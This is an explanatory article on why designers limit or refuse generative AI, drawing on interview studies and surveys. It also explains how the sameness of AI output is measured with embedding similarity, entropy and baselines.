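# Why designers choose not to use generative AI, and whether its output is all alike

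## What non-use and homogenisation mean, and how sameness is measured

Generative AI is software that learns from large collections of examples to produce text, images, code or layouts from a written request, called a prompt. The tools reached working designers in the early 2020s. Many designers now use them for only part of their work, and some will not use them at all. One reason they give is that the output looks generic, so relying on it would erase what makes their own work or a client's brand recognisable. Researchers have tried to measure whether AI output is in fact all alike, using several methods that do not all measure the same thing.

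*Four reasons why AI isn't going to replace Branding Designers*, an undated post from Begin Studio, describes how the designer who runs this branding practice for small businesses uses AI for some tasks but not others. She writes one Pinterest caption and has AI rewrite it twenty times, and she uses AI to widen the background of photographs, but she never asks it for design ideas or colour palettes. As an exercise, she once gave a short brief to the AI in a test version of Photoshop and asked for logos. It returned the same generic imagery whether she asked for a minimal logo or a serif typeface, and when she wanted a particular light pink it gave her an ordinary one. The tools have improved a good deal since, so her trial is weak evidence about current models. But a better model would not remove her other reason for not using AI for ideas, which is that coming up with them is her favourite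 part of the job.

Ragged Edge, a branding agency, used AI for a different part of the work when it designed the identity of Zar, a currency conversion service. Creative Boom's *Max Ottignon* reports a conference talk in which Ottignon, the agency's co-founder, described the year-long project. The team began with the idea of a rock, to stand for the stability of the dollar. They used AI to try out many visual directions, then carved out the letters and developed the logo themselves. Both the agency and the designer who lets AI reword her captions but keeps it away from ideas practise selective non-use, which means deliberately leaving AI out of particular tasks, projects or stages of work while using it in others.

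### Non-use, lack of access, bans and refusal

Researchers in human-computer interaction, the study of how people work with computers, took up non-use well before designers had image generators. Satchell and Dourish, in *Beyond The User* (2009), complained that their field treated anyone who did not use a technology as someone who did not use it yet. They listed six forms of non-use:

- lagging adoption, where people will probably come round later;
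- active resistance;
- disenchantment, a reluctant or partial use tinged with nostalgia;
- disenfranchisement, where money, geography, disability or infrastructure shuts people out;
- displacement, where somebody else operates the technology on a person's behalf;
- disinterest.

They offered the list as provisional and drew their examples from studies of other topics, so it provides terms for the forms of non-use but doesn't show how common each one is. Their main point was that non-use "is not an absence or a gap".

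Baumer, Burrell and colleagues (2015), in *On the Importance and Implications of Studying Technology Non-Use*, doubted that people divide into users and non-users, and preferred to see non-use as something a person keeps renegotiating. One of their examples is close to the case of designers and generative AI. Jonathan Lukens studied visual artists who avoid Photoshop for specific portions of their work, and found that avoiding it could take as much deliberate effort as using it. Baumer and colleagues suggested that researchers look at what people do in place of the technology.

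This literature helps to separate four situations that a survey question such as "do you use AI?" would lump together.

A designer may not use generative AI because they lack access to it, rather than by choice. *Why study technology non-use?*, by Baumer, Ames and colleagues, borrows the sociologist Sally Wyatt's terms "excluded", for people who never could use a technology, and "expelled", for those who lost access to it. In design, the barrier can be a subscription. One interviewee in *Beyond Automation* (2025), a study of people who design apps and websites, pointed out that a tool was open only to customers on a certain plan.

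A designer may also avoid AI because of a ban. Tech Square ATL's *Why Some UX Designers Aren't Using AI* describes one who doesn't object to AI but uploads nothing to the cloud because her company forbids it. From outside, it can be hard to tell a ban from a preference. In *How Professional Visual Artists are Negotiating Generative AI in the Workplace*, Jiang, Taylor and Agnew (2026) quote one artist who said that most conventions ban AI from the area where artists sell their work, and another who said that clients chose them partly for not using it. They also describe a 3D artist who does not use image generators but still had to work from AI images that clients sent in, an unwanted form of what Satchell and Dourish call displacement.

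Refusal is a settled decision not to use generative AI at all, often on ethical or economic grounds. In Creative Boom's *Have your views on AI changed?* (2026), community member Todd Walker called the technology a "nonstarter" and cited stolen art, ecological damage and lost livelihoods. Refusal can go beyond a person's own choice of tools. Some of the artists in *I Just Don't Want My Work Being Fed Into The AI Blender* (2026) also took their art off searchable platforms.

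The remaining situation is selective non-use, and Begin Studio and Ragged Edge are examples. Cha and Wong (2025), in *Understanding Socio-technical Factors Configuring AI Non-Use in UX Work Practices*, interviewed designers in this position, whose reasons went well beyond appearance. These situations are not sharply separated, because a person's position can change or never fully form. In Dimmitt (2026), *Four creatives on defining their boundaries with AI*, the designer Kitiya Palaskas experimented with AI for a year and then dropped it, while the artist Lily Cummins simply found no place for it in her self-portraits, though she also has ethical worries.

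Walker's objection would hold even if every image a model made were original. The number of people who abstain from generative AI is therefore not evidence that its output is alike, and that claim has to be supported separately.

### Four claims inside one complaint

Generic output meets the request but would suit almost any other client equally well, because it follows the most common forms. Ottignon's agency demonstrated this by inventing a brand called Levo in half a day, with a friendly name, a warm logotype, a modern palette and a snappy slogan. Ottignon then asked the audience whether Levo sold tomato sauce or payments, and nothing in the design indicated which.

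Homogenisation means that the items in a body of work become more alike. It is a property of a collection, whereas a single logo can be judged generic. Either can occur without the other. For example, ten logos might each be bland in a different way, and ten posters for one festival might closely resemble one another but look like nothing else in the city.

"AI output all looks the same" can mean any of these:

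1. One model gives similar answers when a person asks repeatedly or changes the request. This is within-model sameness.
2. Different models give similar answers to the same request, or between-model sameness.
3. People who work with AI produce work that is more alike than the work of people without it.
4. A whole field narrows. Its collective diversity, the variety across everything its members produce, falls.

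*Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (Dhingra, 2026) reviews research on variety in the output of language models and finds separate bodies of work on the first three.

Evidence for one of these claims is not evidence for another. If five models each drew the same homepage every time, but a different one from the other four, a client who consulted all five would still see five distinct designs. If each model instead varied a lot, but over the same twenty layouts, a user of any one would see plenty of choice and gain nothing by switching to another. Neither result shows how similar designs will be once people are involved, because a designer may throw away nine drafts in ten and redraw the last. Sameness across the field depends on how many designers use AI, for which stages, and on what everyone else is doing.

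*DOGS* (2026), which proposes a way of prompting image generators for logos, compared methods on 150 briefs, with five images for each, and scored how much the images for one brief differed. One method, which added nothing to the brief, produced the same image each time and so scored zero for diversity. With the image generator FLUX, it also had the highest score for aesthetics, so a test that measures only aesthetics can miss a total lack of variety. The zero applies only to one set-up, however. Five images from one generator can't show between-model sameness, which here would mean a different generator drawing the same logo.

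### Putting a number on it

Most studies begin by turning each text or image into an embedding, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. A separate model, trained to give similar items similar numbers, computes the list. Each embedding is like an arrow pointing somewhere in a space with one dimension for each number.

The usual similarity score for two embeddings *a* and *b* is the cosine of the angle between the arrows:

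$$\cos(a,b)=\frac{a\cdot b}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert}=\frac{\sum_k a_k b_k}{\sqrt{\sum_k a_k^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_k b_k^2}}$$

The top line multiplies the matching numbers in the two lists and adds up the products. The bottom line divides by the lengths of the arrows, so only their direction affects the result. The result is 1 when the arrows point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

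For example, three logos might have toy embeddings of two numbers each: A = (3, 4), B = (4, 3) and C = (4, −3). Drawn as arrows, all three have length 5. To find the similarity of two logos, we multiply their matching numbers, add the products and divide by the two lengths multiplied together, 25. The similarity is (12 + 12)/25 = 0.96 for A and B, (12 − 12)/25 = 0 for A and C, and (16 − 9)/25 = 0.28 for B and C.

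One minus the similarity is the distinctiveness of a pair. To score a whole set of *n* items, one averages over every pair:

$$D=\frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j}\bigl(1-\cos(x_i,x_j)\bigr)$$

The three pairs of logos have distinctiveness scores of 0.04, 1 and 0.72, with a mean of about 0.59. Fifty designs make 1,225 pairs, which a computer can compare quickly.

This mean pairwise distinctiveness is convenient because no one has to sort the designs by hand, but it has two weaknesses. It is an average, so two tight clusters far apart can score the same as an even spread. The embedding also determines in advance which similarities count. Rios-Sialer (2026) points out in *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* that a model can use a broad vocabulary and still repeat one meaning, so its output looks varied by one measure and monotonous by another. Designs may have the opposite problem, with different subjects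 but the same style. An embedding that mostly reflects subject matter will put a bakery's website far from a law firm's even if both have the same rounded cards and gradient, which are what designers complain about.

The other common measure starts from categories. Someone, or some program, sorts the designs into forms and works out the share *p* of each. The Shannon entropy of those shares, named after the founder of information theory, is

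$$H=-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i$$

and its exponential, e to the power *H*, is the effective number of forms. Suppose 70% of a set of designs share one form and three other forms have 10% each. The common form contributes 0.7 × 0.357 ≈ 0.250. Each of the others contributes 0.1 × 2.303 ≈ 0.230, or 0.691 for the three. The entropy is about 0.940, and e^0.940 is about 2.6. A plain count would give four forms. The effective number is lower because most of the designs sit in one of them: the set has as much variety as one with about 2.6 equally common forms. Four forms at 25% each would score exactly 4, and a set with a single form would score 1.

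Rios-Sialer describes the diversity of a community as roughly the average rarity of its members. In the formula, −ln *p* is large for a rare form and small for a common one, and entropy is the average of −ln *p* over all the designs.

The effective number depends on how the designs are sorted, though. If a stricter judge splits the 70% form into two equal variants, such as left-aligned and centred versions of the same layout, the number rises from 2.6 to about 4.2 with no change in the designs. Rios-Sialer also objects that such measures treat two members of the same group as equally rare, however odd one of them may be. A careful study would publish its categories or report a distinctiveness score next to the effective number.

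### Why a score needs a baseline

A mean similarity of 0.85 is neither high nor low in itself, because different embedding models give different typical values, even for unrelated items. Answers to the same brief also resemble each other whoever writes them. Ten people designing a homepage for the same dentist will all mention teeth, opening hours and appointments, and most will put a booking button near the top. If ten AI pages average 0.85 and ten pages by human designers average 0.83, the brief accounts for nearly all the sameness. If the human pages average 0.60, the model is adding a good deal of sameness beyond what the brief produces. A study therefore needs a baseline, ideally human work on the same brief, similar in length and number and measured with the same embedding model.

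Dhingra cites a study of essays by Moon and colleagues, which measured how much new variety each additional essay brought to a growing collection. The gain shrank for both human and model-written essays, but faster for the model-written ones. Any collection of essays on common topics will show some decline, so without the human baseline, the model's decline could have been mistaken for proof of homogenisation. Much of the dispute over whether different language models give the same answers is about which baseline is fair.

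Each of the four claims calls for its own comparison:

| Claim | Items to compare | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| One model repeats itself | Several answers from one model to one brief | Answers to that brief from as many people |
| Different models resemble one another | One answer from each model to the same brief | One answer from each of as many people, and repeated answers from a single model |
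| People who use AI produce work more alike | Work by people with AI | Work on the same task by similar people without it |
| A field narrows | Work from across the field now | Work from across the field before AI spread |

A high similarity score can be desirable, and Dhingra argues that the value of variety depends on the task. Ottignon wants a brand to stay consistent for years, and the interface designers Tech Square ATL describes need their screens to match across platforms and devices. The complaint about homogenisation concerns similarity between companies, so a study of it has to compare designs from different companies.

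A baseline is hardest to get for a whole field. According to Ottignon, branding had been generic for years before AI made it worse. A comparison of today's brands with those of the early 2020s would therefore need samples from several earlier years to separate AI's effect from the existing trend.

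## Interviews with designers who put AI tools aside

Inha Cha and Richmond Wong interviewed 15 user experience (UX) workers, who research how people use apps and websites, then design and test them. The workers' employers were in fields such as healthcare, finance and streaming. All 15 had tried AI tools and at some point chosen to put them aside. Cha, a doctoral student at Georgia Tech advised by Wong, had designed AI products in South Korea before the study. Cha and Wong spoke only to people who had stopped using AI for some of their work, so the interviews can show why designers stop but not how many do.

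### Why 15 UX practitioners stopped

Some of their reasons concern design systems, which are companies' libraries of approved buttons, type sizes, colours and spacings, with rules for combining them. A design system keeps a product looking the same on a phone and a laptop, but a generative tool may well invent a new button where the library already has one. Tech Square ATL reports that one participant told Cha, "UX isn't necessarily a generative process." Several said that repairing AI output took longer than working from scratch would have. This complaint is close to the opposite of saying that AI output is all alike, because the tool varied things that the designers needed it to repeat.

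Other participants did not want to skip the research. UX designers often write personas, invented profiles of typical users, to keep a team's attention on the people it is designing for. One participant said the value of a persona comes from building it, which involves holding the interviews, picking up subtle cues and developing empathy. A persona from an AI tool might read just as well, but the designer would not have met any users.

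Many also trusted their own judgement of people more than a model's. Several called AI summaries of interviews "flat" or "shallow". One said the tools quickly find patterns in transcripts but miss emotional tone and contradictory behaviour. Another pointed to the gap between what users say and what they do. Part of this was self-defence, since Cha found participants worried that people outside UX would see AI as a full replacement for them.

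The remaining reasons are confidentiality and company policy. One designer avoids generative AI entirely on confidential projects. In healthcare and finance, even the appearance of misusing data can cause trouble. Startups often have vague rules that leave designers guessing, while in large companies the legal, security and leadership teams may all have a say before anyone can use a new tool. One participant called the result a "gray zone", in which cautious teams avoid AI.

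Cha and Wong treat these reasons as a system. A designer might stop using a plugin because it clashes with the design system, offends her ethics and breaks a data protection law, and fixing only one of these problems would not persuade her to use it again. *AI Tools Adoption across the Double Diamond Workflow* (2026) criticizes earlier research for describing non-adoption as a general attitude. That description does not fit these 15 designers well, because the same person could use AI for one task and refuse it for the next.

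### Efficiency, and who decides

The same research group then studied how workplaces adopt AI. *The Values of Value in AI Adoption* (Cha, Wieczorek and Wong, 2026) describes online workshops with 15 designers recruited between May and July 2025 in the United States, Canada and South Korea. The designers met in five groups for about two and a half hours. Each chose one of three invented situations (a boss who orders everyone to use AI, a client with strict compliance rules, or a team with mixed feelings) and worked out how the team should discuss, explore, test, select and adapt a tool. All but one then had an individual interview of about half an hour.

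Most participants wanted AI for its efficiency, but few could say whether they were getting it. Companies counted sign-ups and downloads, and one product designer admitted that she relied on colleagues' informal impressions because a proper test was impractical. Nobody counted the extra work the tools created through repeated prompting, checking, and correcting errors. Two participants said the constant checking added to their workload. Cha and Wong's interviewees had made the same complaint about repair time, so it came from two separately recruited groups, though both relied on memory and nobody timed the work.

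Participants also weighed the speed of AI against its effect on their professional standing. One product designer had automated his transcription, interview analysis and requirements documents, and now feared that his managers would find him easy to replace. Some participants used AI for early drafts but kept it out of the final deliverables in a single project.

Management usually decided which tools to adopt. One participant said compliance approval sometimes arrived in week seven of an eight-week project. Some clients banned AI. But a senior consultant described having to push team members to use AI despite their ethical objections. Those team members would answer "yes" on a survey of AI use even though they would rather refuse it. A senior product designer said his company wanted him to generate interfaces with AI, and called the results "currently trash".

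Cha and colleagues draw on the anthropologist David Graeber, who distinguished economic value from values, meaning what people care about. They argue that "efficiency" mixes the two, and that what matters most is who decides when to use AI. As an example of workers gaining a say, they cite the Writers Guild of America, the screenwriters' union, which negotiated limits on AI in scriptwriting. They doubt that consulting staff achieves much without such collective bargaining.

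### What designers say about generic output

Generic output hardly comes up in either study. Cha and Wong's participants used "flat" to describe written summaries in the research stage that lost people's feelings, not designs that looked alike. None of the 14 main findings that Cha and colleagues list from the workshops concerns generic output. The closest remark came from a senior UX designer in finance, who noticed colleagues accepting AI's answer because it was less political than arguing, and who missed the debate. If teams stop producing rival ideas, their work could become more alike even where the model offers plenty of variety, but she was describing her colleagues' behaviour and had no designs to compare.

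Idea generation is where one would expect to hear the complaint, and *Beyond Automation* deals with exactly that stage. Its researchers interviewed 19 designers about research, inspiration and early prototypes. Eight gave reasons for leaving AI out of their professional work:

- their current job did not need it;
- the images were blurry;
- a general model was not accurate enough for a specialised company;
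- they did not know the tools well;
- company rules restricted them;
- the better tools cost too much.

Nobody in that group is quoted as saying that the results all looked alike. The word "generic" comes from a design student who used the image generator Midjourney a lot and kept using it. She was complaining about similarity among one model's outputs. She said AI usually starts from "a generic set of designs" and changes it a little, and she wanted variants that differed more.

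However, participants often made the related complaint that AI produced plenty of ideas that did not suit the project's brand, market or users, which made the work generic. They mostly asked for better tools, such as a way to enter brand colours and guidelines, rather than citing the problem as a reason not to use AI.

Park, Eirich and colleagues (2024), in *We Are Visual Thinkers, Not Verbal Thinkers!*, interviewed 16 designers at BMW between October and December 2023, all of whom had at least tried generative tools. Seven said they struggled to write effective prompts, and four kept AI away from the more critical team projects for reasons of confidentiality. The researchers labelled the transcripts with 131 codes, grouped the codes into 23 themes and kept four: interfaces for visual thinkers, support for back-and-forth design work, control over prompts, and human experience. The code "Generic/typical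 results" is in a group called "What AI Doesn't Do Well", beside codes for a lack of novelty and for an "AI-like" look, but it is not among the four final themes.

The final themes don't reliably show how often genericness came up, because the researchers wanted to improve the interfaces and chose the themes that best reflected difficulties with using the tools. Some remarks under those themes are close to complaints of genericness. An interior designer said the AI pictures had "no soul", and an interaction designer found that relying on Midjourney alone could make things look too artificial. Another said its variations were either too similar to the first idea or too different. But one interior designer had the opposite problem of getting a thousand ideas in a day, which he thought might be no help at all.

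The BMW designers also had habits that could make AI images more alike. They searched Midjourney for pictures close to the one they wanted, studied the prompts behind them and tried to reproduce the results. Teams saved and reused successful prompts, which is sensible within one brand. But if designers at rival companies borrow the same public prompts, that accounts for some of the resemblance between their images.

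Industrial designers emphasise control. *AI Tool Adoption and Loyalty among Product, Industrial, and UX/UI Designers* (2026) summarises a study by Abrahamsen and Sjödell, whose 20 experienced participants felt pushed to work faster and saw a danger of leaving minor choices to AI. It also cites workshops by Süner-Pla-Cerdà and colleagues with 32 industrial designers and students, which found a tension between automation and the designer's autonomy. In architecture, *Development and applications of Generative AI in architectural design studios* (2026) reports that workshop participants, including students, doubted the accuracy and completeness of AI output and hesitated to rely on it alone.

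| Study | Closest complaint to "generic" | Who raised it | Stage of work | Place among the reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cha and Wong | "Flat" or "shallow" summaries | Several of 15 | User research | Part of trust in one's own judgement |
| Cha and colleagues | Teams accept AI's answer without debate | One of 15 in particular | Team decisions | Outside the 14 main findings |
| *Beyond Automation* | "A generic set of designs" | One of 19 | Idea generation | A wish for better tools |
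| *Beyond Automation* | Ideas that miss the brand, market or users | Many, with no exact count | Idea generation | A wish for better tools |
| Park and colleagues | "Generic/typical results" | No count | Image generation, mostly for early concepts | One code of 131, outside the final four themes |

In these interviews, people who set AI aside mostly cite time, fit, judgement and rules. Generic output comes up less often, and largely from people who still use the tools. This probably depends on the profession. An interface designer wants a checkout page to resemble others because users already know how those work, while a branding agency is hired to make clients stand out. The branding designers at Begin Studio and Ragged Edge therefore had far more reason to mind sameness than a UX team at a bank. Surveys that cover several design professions are a better guide to how common the complaint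 is.

### Complaints that newer models have overtaken

These interviews cover tools from 2023 to 2025, and some of the objections no longer apply. The designer in *Beyond Automation* rejected AI images as "blurry and smudgy", without detail or realism, but the leading image generators now produce sharp, photorealistic pictures. The BMW designers wanted to give the tool a sketch or a photograph when it expected words, and image generators now accept both. Another participant in *Beyond Automation* complained that when he asked for a different illustration, the tool also changed the title, the description and the button colour. Newer tools can usually edit one part of an image or page without changing the rest. The description of AI-generated interfaces as "trash" dates from mid-2025, and models have since become far better at building working ones.

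Better models do less to address designers' other reasons for not using AI. Improving the model doesn't lift a client's ban or remove a designer's wish to meet users in person. Designers may have fewer errors to correct now, but whoever signs off the work still has to check for them.

Sameness does not go away as picture quality improves, either. In the logo test described earlier, the method with the highest aesthetic score on one image generator returned the same image each time. The age of these interviews is therefore a good reason to discount the complaints about blur, but not the student's complaint about variants that barely differ.

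### From "designers find it generic" to "it is generic"

Even if every participant had called AI output generic, their answers would describe their reasons for putting the tools aside, and showing that the output is in fact generic would take more evidence.

Whether AI output seems all alike depends on what it is compared with. A UX designer in *Beyond Automation* recalled that before AI, when she wanted a picture of a smiling woman carrying a bag, she searched Google and found something close to what many other designers had already put in their portfolios. AI made a picture to her description, so she found its output more distinctive than stock images. A branding designer who compares AI output with a year of custom drawing would find it less distinctive.

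Designers also see a skewed sample of AI work. They notice and remember the generic cases, while a page that a skilled colleague made with AI and then reworked may pass for human work. When designers try a tool themselves, repeated requests show only how similar that one tool's outputs are to one another.

If interviewees don't complain that AI output is generic, that proves as little as if they do. No one raised worries about copyright in the *Beyond Automation* interviews, and the researchers note that they had not prompted the topic. Genericness may have gone unmentioned for the same reason. The samples are also small. Even if one designer in five thought the output generic and always said so, a random sample of 19 would include one such person or none about 8% of the time. These samples were not random, either. Park and colleagues, for example, found nine of their 16 participants through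 referrals from other interviewees.

The testimony still has value. Professional designers see a great deal of work, and when they say an idea could belong to any client, they are making an expert judgement of fit, which similarity scores measure poorly. The interviews therefore give reason to suspect that AI's first drafts often fit a particular brand poorly. They do not establish how alike the drafts are, and giving many models the same interface briefs is a better way to test that.

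### Friction and judgement

Apart from whether AI output is all alike, a designer could choose not to use AI because she believes people learn to judge designs through the difficulty of making them. On this view, a designer can tell a good layout from a passable one only after making many small choices, about spacing or wording or the order of a form, and seeing some of them fail. An AI tool makes those choices itself, so someone who relies on it early in a career may end up approving designs without the experience to see what is wrong with them.

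This argument recurs throughout the interviews. The participant who valued building personas applied it to research. In the workshops, a design intern asked which "muscles" go unused when a tool does the work, and senior designers thought juniors were the most likely to rely on AI too much. Shukla, Bui and colleagues (2025), in *De-skilling, Cognitive Offloading, and Misplaced Responsibilities*, found similar worries in more than 120 articles and Reddit discussions by UX practitioners. De-skilling is the loss of an ability through disuse, and cognitive offloading is handing the thinking to a tool. One workshop participant said a researcher at his previous workplace had fed large datasets into an AI tool and got results that looked plausible but were wrong. He caught the errors because he already had a background in quantitative work.

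Friction may also help early in a project. Participants in *Beyond Automation* liked to start on paper, and found that tools that immediately produce a polished screen narrowed their thinking when used too early. The researchers cite Kaya and Acar, who found that people's ideas grow more original as a session goes on, because they stop drawing on memory and start using their imagination. A designer who accepts the tool's first good answer may never reach these more original ideas.

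The evidence for lasting harm is thin. Participants feared for their skills, but none of the interview studies tested anyone's skills before and after a period with AI. The argument also applies only to some tasks. Participants wanted AI to name the frames in their design files and resize screens for tablets, and doing either by hand probably teaches little judgement. The argument therefore supports selective non-use, keeping AI out of the tasks that teach something, and it is stronger for an intern than for someone with 25 years' experience.

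The intern's worry is also about process, and it would be just as strong whether AI homepages were all strikingly original or all identical. Designers who abstain to protect their judgement may have an excellent reason, but their choice is not evidence that AI output is generic.

Defenders of friction can answer that a loss of skill among individual designers could make a whole field's work more alike over time, because designers with weak judgement will let more ordinary drafts through. This prediction is plausible. Testing it would mean giving the same briefs to designers who learned their trade with AI and to similar designers who learned without it, then comparing the variety of the two sets of work.

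## Surveys of who uses AI in design and who refuses

Two surveys of generative AI use among artists and designers, from the same few months, found nearly opposite results. Jiang and colleagues surveyed 378 professional visual artists, of whom 85% said they never use generative AI in their work, 88% never use image generators, and 99% dislike the technology. In *AI Tools Adoption across the Double Diamond Workflow*, Sepideh Tajarmakan and Khashayar Hojjati Emami surveyed 443 designers, of whom 79.7% said they had used AI in at least one phase of their latest project.

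| | Artists | Designers |
|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 378, including illustrators, graphic designers, videographers and tattoo artists | 443, three-quarters of them in product, industrial or UX/UI (app and website) design |
| Dates | October 2025 to January 2026 | August 2025 to February 2026 |
| Location | 218 of the 372 who gave a location live in the United States | 47% live in Iran |
| Recruitment | Convention flyers and artists' own networks | LinkedIn messages, Facebook and Telegram design groups, forwarding |
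| What counts as use | Any answer other than "never" | A "yes" for at least one of four phases |
| Share using AI | 15% | 79.7% |

### Why the two results differ

Chance cannot explain the gap of about 65 points, because each percentage would have a margin of error of about four points if both samples were random.

Recruitment probably explains a lot of it. Harry Jiang, a professional illustrator and the first author of the artists' survey, asked artists in a personal network to post a screening form on Bluesky, Instagram, Discord and other platforms. People who could prove they were professionals, for instance with a portfolio, then received a link to the survey. This check excluded people who weren't professionals but did nothing to balance opinions. Jiang and colleagues also presented the survey as a study of AI's impact on the workplace, which they acknowledge may have attracted people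 with strong negative views. The designers' consent form, by contrast, described a study of "AI tools in design workflows", so designers who had never used such tools had little reason to take part.

If exactly half of a population used AI, a survey would find 85% non-users if they were 5.7 times as likely to answer as users (85 divided by 15). Another survey would find 79.7% users if they were 3.9 times as likely to answer as non-users (79.7 divided by 20.3). Such ratios are possible when people forward a link to friends who think as they do, but they are so large that some of the gap between the surveys is probably real.

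Occupation explains part of the real difference. An image generator produces what an illustrator sells. A UX designer also writes research summaries and problem statements, and can hand those to a chatbot without giving up any drawing. Only 40 of the 443 designers were graphic designers, so the two samples have little overlap in occupation.

Adobe's *How Creatives are thinking about AI* (2026) helps show how much occupation matters, because it put the same questions to several professions. It surveyed nearly 2,000 creatives in the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan. Among graphic designers, 41% use AI daily and 54% are excited about it, compared with 34% of illustrators and artists who use it daily and 42% of illustrators who are excited about it. Illustrators are warier, but differences of 7 and 12 points are far too small to account for a gap of 65 points. A quarter of Adobe's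 illustrators were sceptical or opposed, while nearly all of Jiang's respondents, many of them also illustrators, disliked AI. Much of that contrast must therefore come from who answered. Adobe's sample is biased in the other direction, because the company sells AI tools and dropped anyone who said they were not at all familiar with AI. The true figure for illustrators probably lies between the two surveys.

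The wording of the questions also affects the reported figures. Tajarmakan and Hojjati Emami counted AI features inside ordinary software, such as Photoshop's Generative Fill, and classed a designer who had asked ChatGPT one research question as an adopter. They also found that people report more use when asked specific questions than general ones. On a general checklist of design steps, 107 designers ticked the final phase, but 182 said they had used AI in it when a later question asked about that phase alone. The artists' 85% may therefore not account for some occasional use.

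The two surveys' results are closer when only image generators are counted. Designers reported using these tools mostly in the third phase, when 52% used AI of any kind, so probably no more than about half used an image generator on that project. The comparable figure for the artists is 12%.

Region, on the other hand, makes the gap look smaller. The companion paper *AI Tool Adoption and Loyalty among Product, Industrial, and UX/UI Designers* analyses 337 of the same respondents. It estimates that designers in Iran had 0.45 times the odds of using AI (the chance of using it divided by the chance of not using it) that designers elsewhere had, after allowing for role, project type, experience and education. If 90% of designers elsewhere used AI, their odds would be 9 to 1, and the odds in Iran would be about 4 to 1, or 80%. With fewer Iranian respondents, the survey would probably have found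 even more use. The companion paper suggests that access to AI tools may be narrower in Iran, in which case some of the non-users there had no choice.

Jiang and colleagues say their results do not represent all professional visual artists, but *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?* (2026) cites their survey as evidence that the artistic community as a whole has rejected AI. It also describes the 85% who never use AI as having "completely refused" to use it. Most of them may well have refused, but an artist whose clients forbid AI would also answer "never".

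### Use falls as a project goes on

The designers' survey followed the Double Diamond, a widely used model of the design process from Britain's Design Council. It pictures a project as two diamonds side by side, because designers widen their options and then narrow them, first to settle on the problem and then to settle on the solution. This makes four phases:

- Discover, for research and open exploration;
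- Define, for turning the findings into a clear statement of the problem;
- Develop, for generating and prototyping possible solutions;
- Deliver, for testing, refining and finishing the chosen one.

| Phase | Designers using AI (of 443) | Share | Most-used kind of tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discover | 318 | 71.8% | Chatbots, 58% of the tools named |
| Define | 290 | 65.5% | Chatbots, 62% |
| Develop | 231 | 52.1% | Standalone image generators, 52% |
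| Deliver | 182 | 41.1% | Chatbots, 52% |

Only 35.1% of the 353 adopters used AI in all four phases. Across the whole sample, 28% used AI throughout their latest project, 20% used it in no phase, and 52% used it in only some phases. Designers who used AI in two phases mostly chose the first two, and those who used it in three mostly added the third. Tajarmakan and Hojjati Emami did not ask whether people left AI out on purpose. Some may have had no need for it, so at most 52% of the sample used AI in some phases and deliberately left it out of others.

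The drop is steepest among UX/UI designers. In the companion paper's statistical model of the answers, a typical UX/UI designer has an 87% chance of using AI in Define and a 44% chance in Develop. For product designers, the chance falls only from 86% to 73%. UX/UI designers begin to build screens in Develop, which is when a tool that ignores the company's library of approved buttons would start to cause trouble. Cha and Wong's interviewees complained about such tools, but the survey did not cover that complaint, so its link to the drop is a guess.

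Industrial designers had the lowest AI adoption overall, at 74% compared with 88% in the other two roles. Once the analysis controlled for project type and country, the difference between roles was no longer statistically significant. The odds of AI use were about a quarter as high for physical projects as for digital ones. Whether designers use AI appears to depend a good deal on whether the tools can make what they are designing.

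Design students show much the same pattern. For *A study of GenAI usage by Design Students*, Broadbent (2026) surveyed students at the Politecnico di Milano in September and October 2025 and reports on the 223 who answered in English. About 68% had used AI to brainstorm and 69% to search for articles and case studies, but only 32% had used it to generate images, diagrams or technical drawings, and 12% for rapid prototyping. Prototyping was also the only AI-assisted activity associated with feeling less creative or feeling less ownership of the project.

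In Adobe's survey, 83% of the creatives who brainstorm use AI for it, against 67% of those who revise work after feedback and 56% of those who review work with clients. Ideas are among the things creatives most often ask AI for, so the branding designer who never does is in a minority. ChatGPT accounted for 45% of the tools that designers named in the Discover phase, though the form listed it as a tick-box, which probably raised that number. If ChatGPT does steer designers towards the same ideas, it does so before they have drawn anything, and they have three more phases in which to move away from those ideas.

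### Ten barriers, none of them about sameness

Tajarmakan and Hojjati Emami gave all 443 respondents a list of barriers to using AI and let them tick as many as applied. For this comparison they used a general yes-or-no question about AI use, to which 359 designers answered "yes" and 84 "no".

| Barrier | Adopters | Non-adopters |
|---|---|---|
| Lack of awareness | 25.9% | 22.6% |
| Low perceived usefulness | 16.4% | 40.5% |
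| Low perceived ease of use | 10.3% | 11.9% |
| Cost | 37.6% | 23.8% |
| Accuracy or reliability | 32.9% | 36.9% |
| Ethical concerns | 23.4% | 22.6% |
| Organisational constraints | 13.4% | 8.3% |
| Workflow incompatibility | 13.4% | 11.9% |
| Job security | 13.4% | 4.8% |
| Other | 15.3% | 14.3% |

Low perceived usefulness is the only barrier that reliably separates people who use AI from those who don't. With ten comparisons, at least one would cross the usual 5% threshold about 40% of the time even if no real differences existed and the tests were independent. The researchers therefore applied the Holm correction, which sets a stricter threshold for the smallest p-value and relaxes it step by step for the others. Cost and job security were significant only before the correction. Both were in any case more common among people who use AI, who are the ones paying for it.

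About 23% of both adopters and non-adopters had ethical concerns, which does not fit well with the idea that ethics keeps designers away from AI. But the sample contains few illustrators, and 84 non-adopters is a small group in which to detect modest differences. Non-adopters also saw the question straight away, while adopters saw it after four sections about the tools they had used.

None of the ten items covers generic output, originality or sameness. A designer who abstains because AI work looks like everybody else's would have had to tick "low perceived usefulness" or write something under "other". The researchers analysed written answers only to identify tools. Complaints about sameness could account for all of the "other" answers, which came from 15% of respondents, and an unknown share of the "low perceived usefulness" answers, so the survey can't show how common the complaint is.

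Broadbent's eleven-item list for students also omits generic output. It includes an item missing from the designers' list, "I want to do it myself", which 53% of the students said discouraged them a lot or a great deal. Only inaccuracy scored higher, at 71%.

### The artists' reasons, and the pressure from employers

Jiang and colleagues collected reasons through optional written answers and did not count them, so the artists' reasons can be sorted but not ranked.

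**Consent and copyright.** One illustrator tried early versions of Midjourney and another image generator, but stopped after learning that their makers had used artists' work without permission. Another stopped using Adobe's software completely, fearing that the company would train AI on clients' work.

An illustrator and designer who tried AI tools for still images and short animations said the tools "consistently failed to produce useable results". A comic artist thought the images looked terrible and was demoralised that part of the public didn't seem to care. None of the artists whom Jiang and colleagues quote complains that the images look alike.

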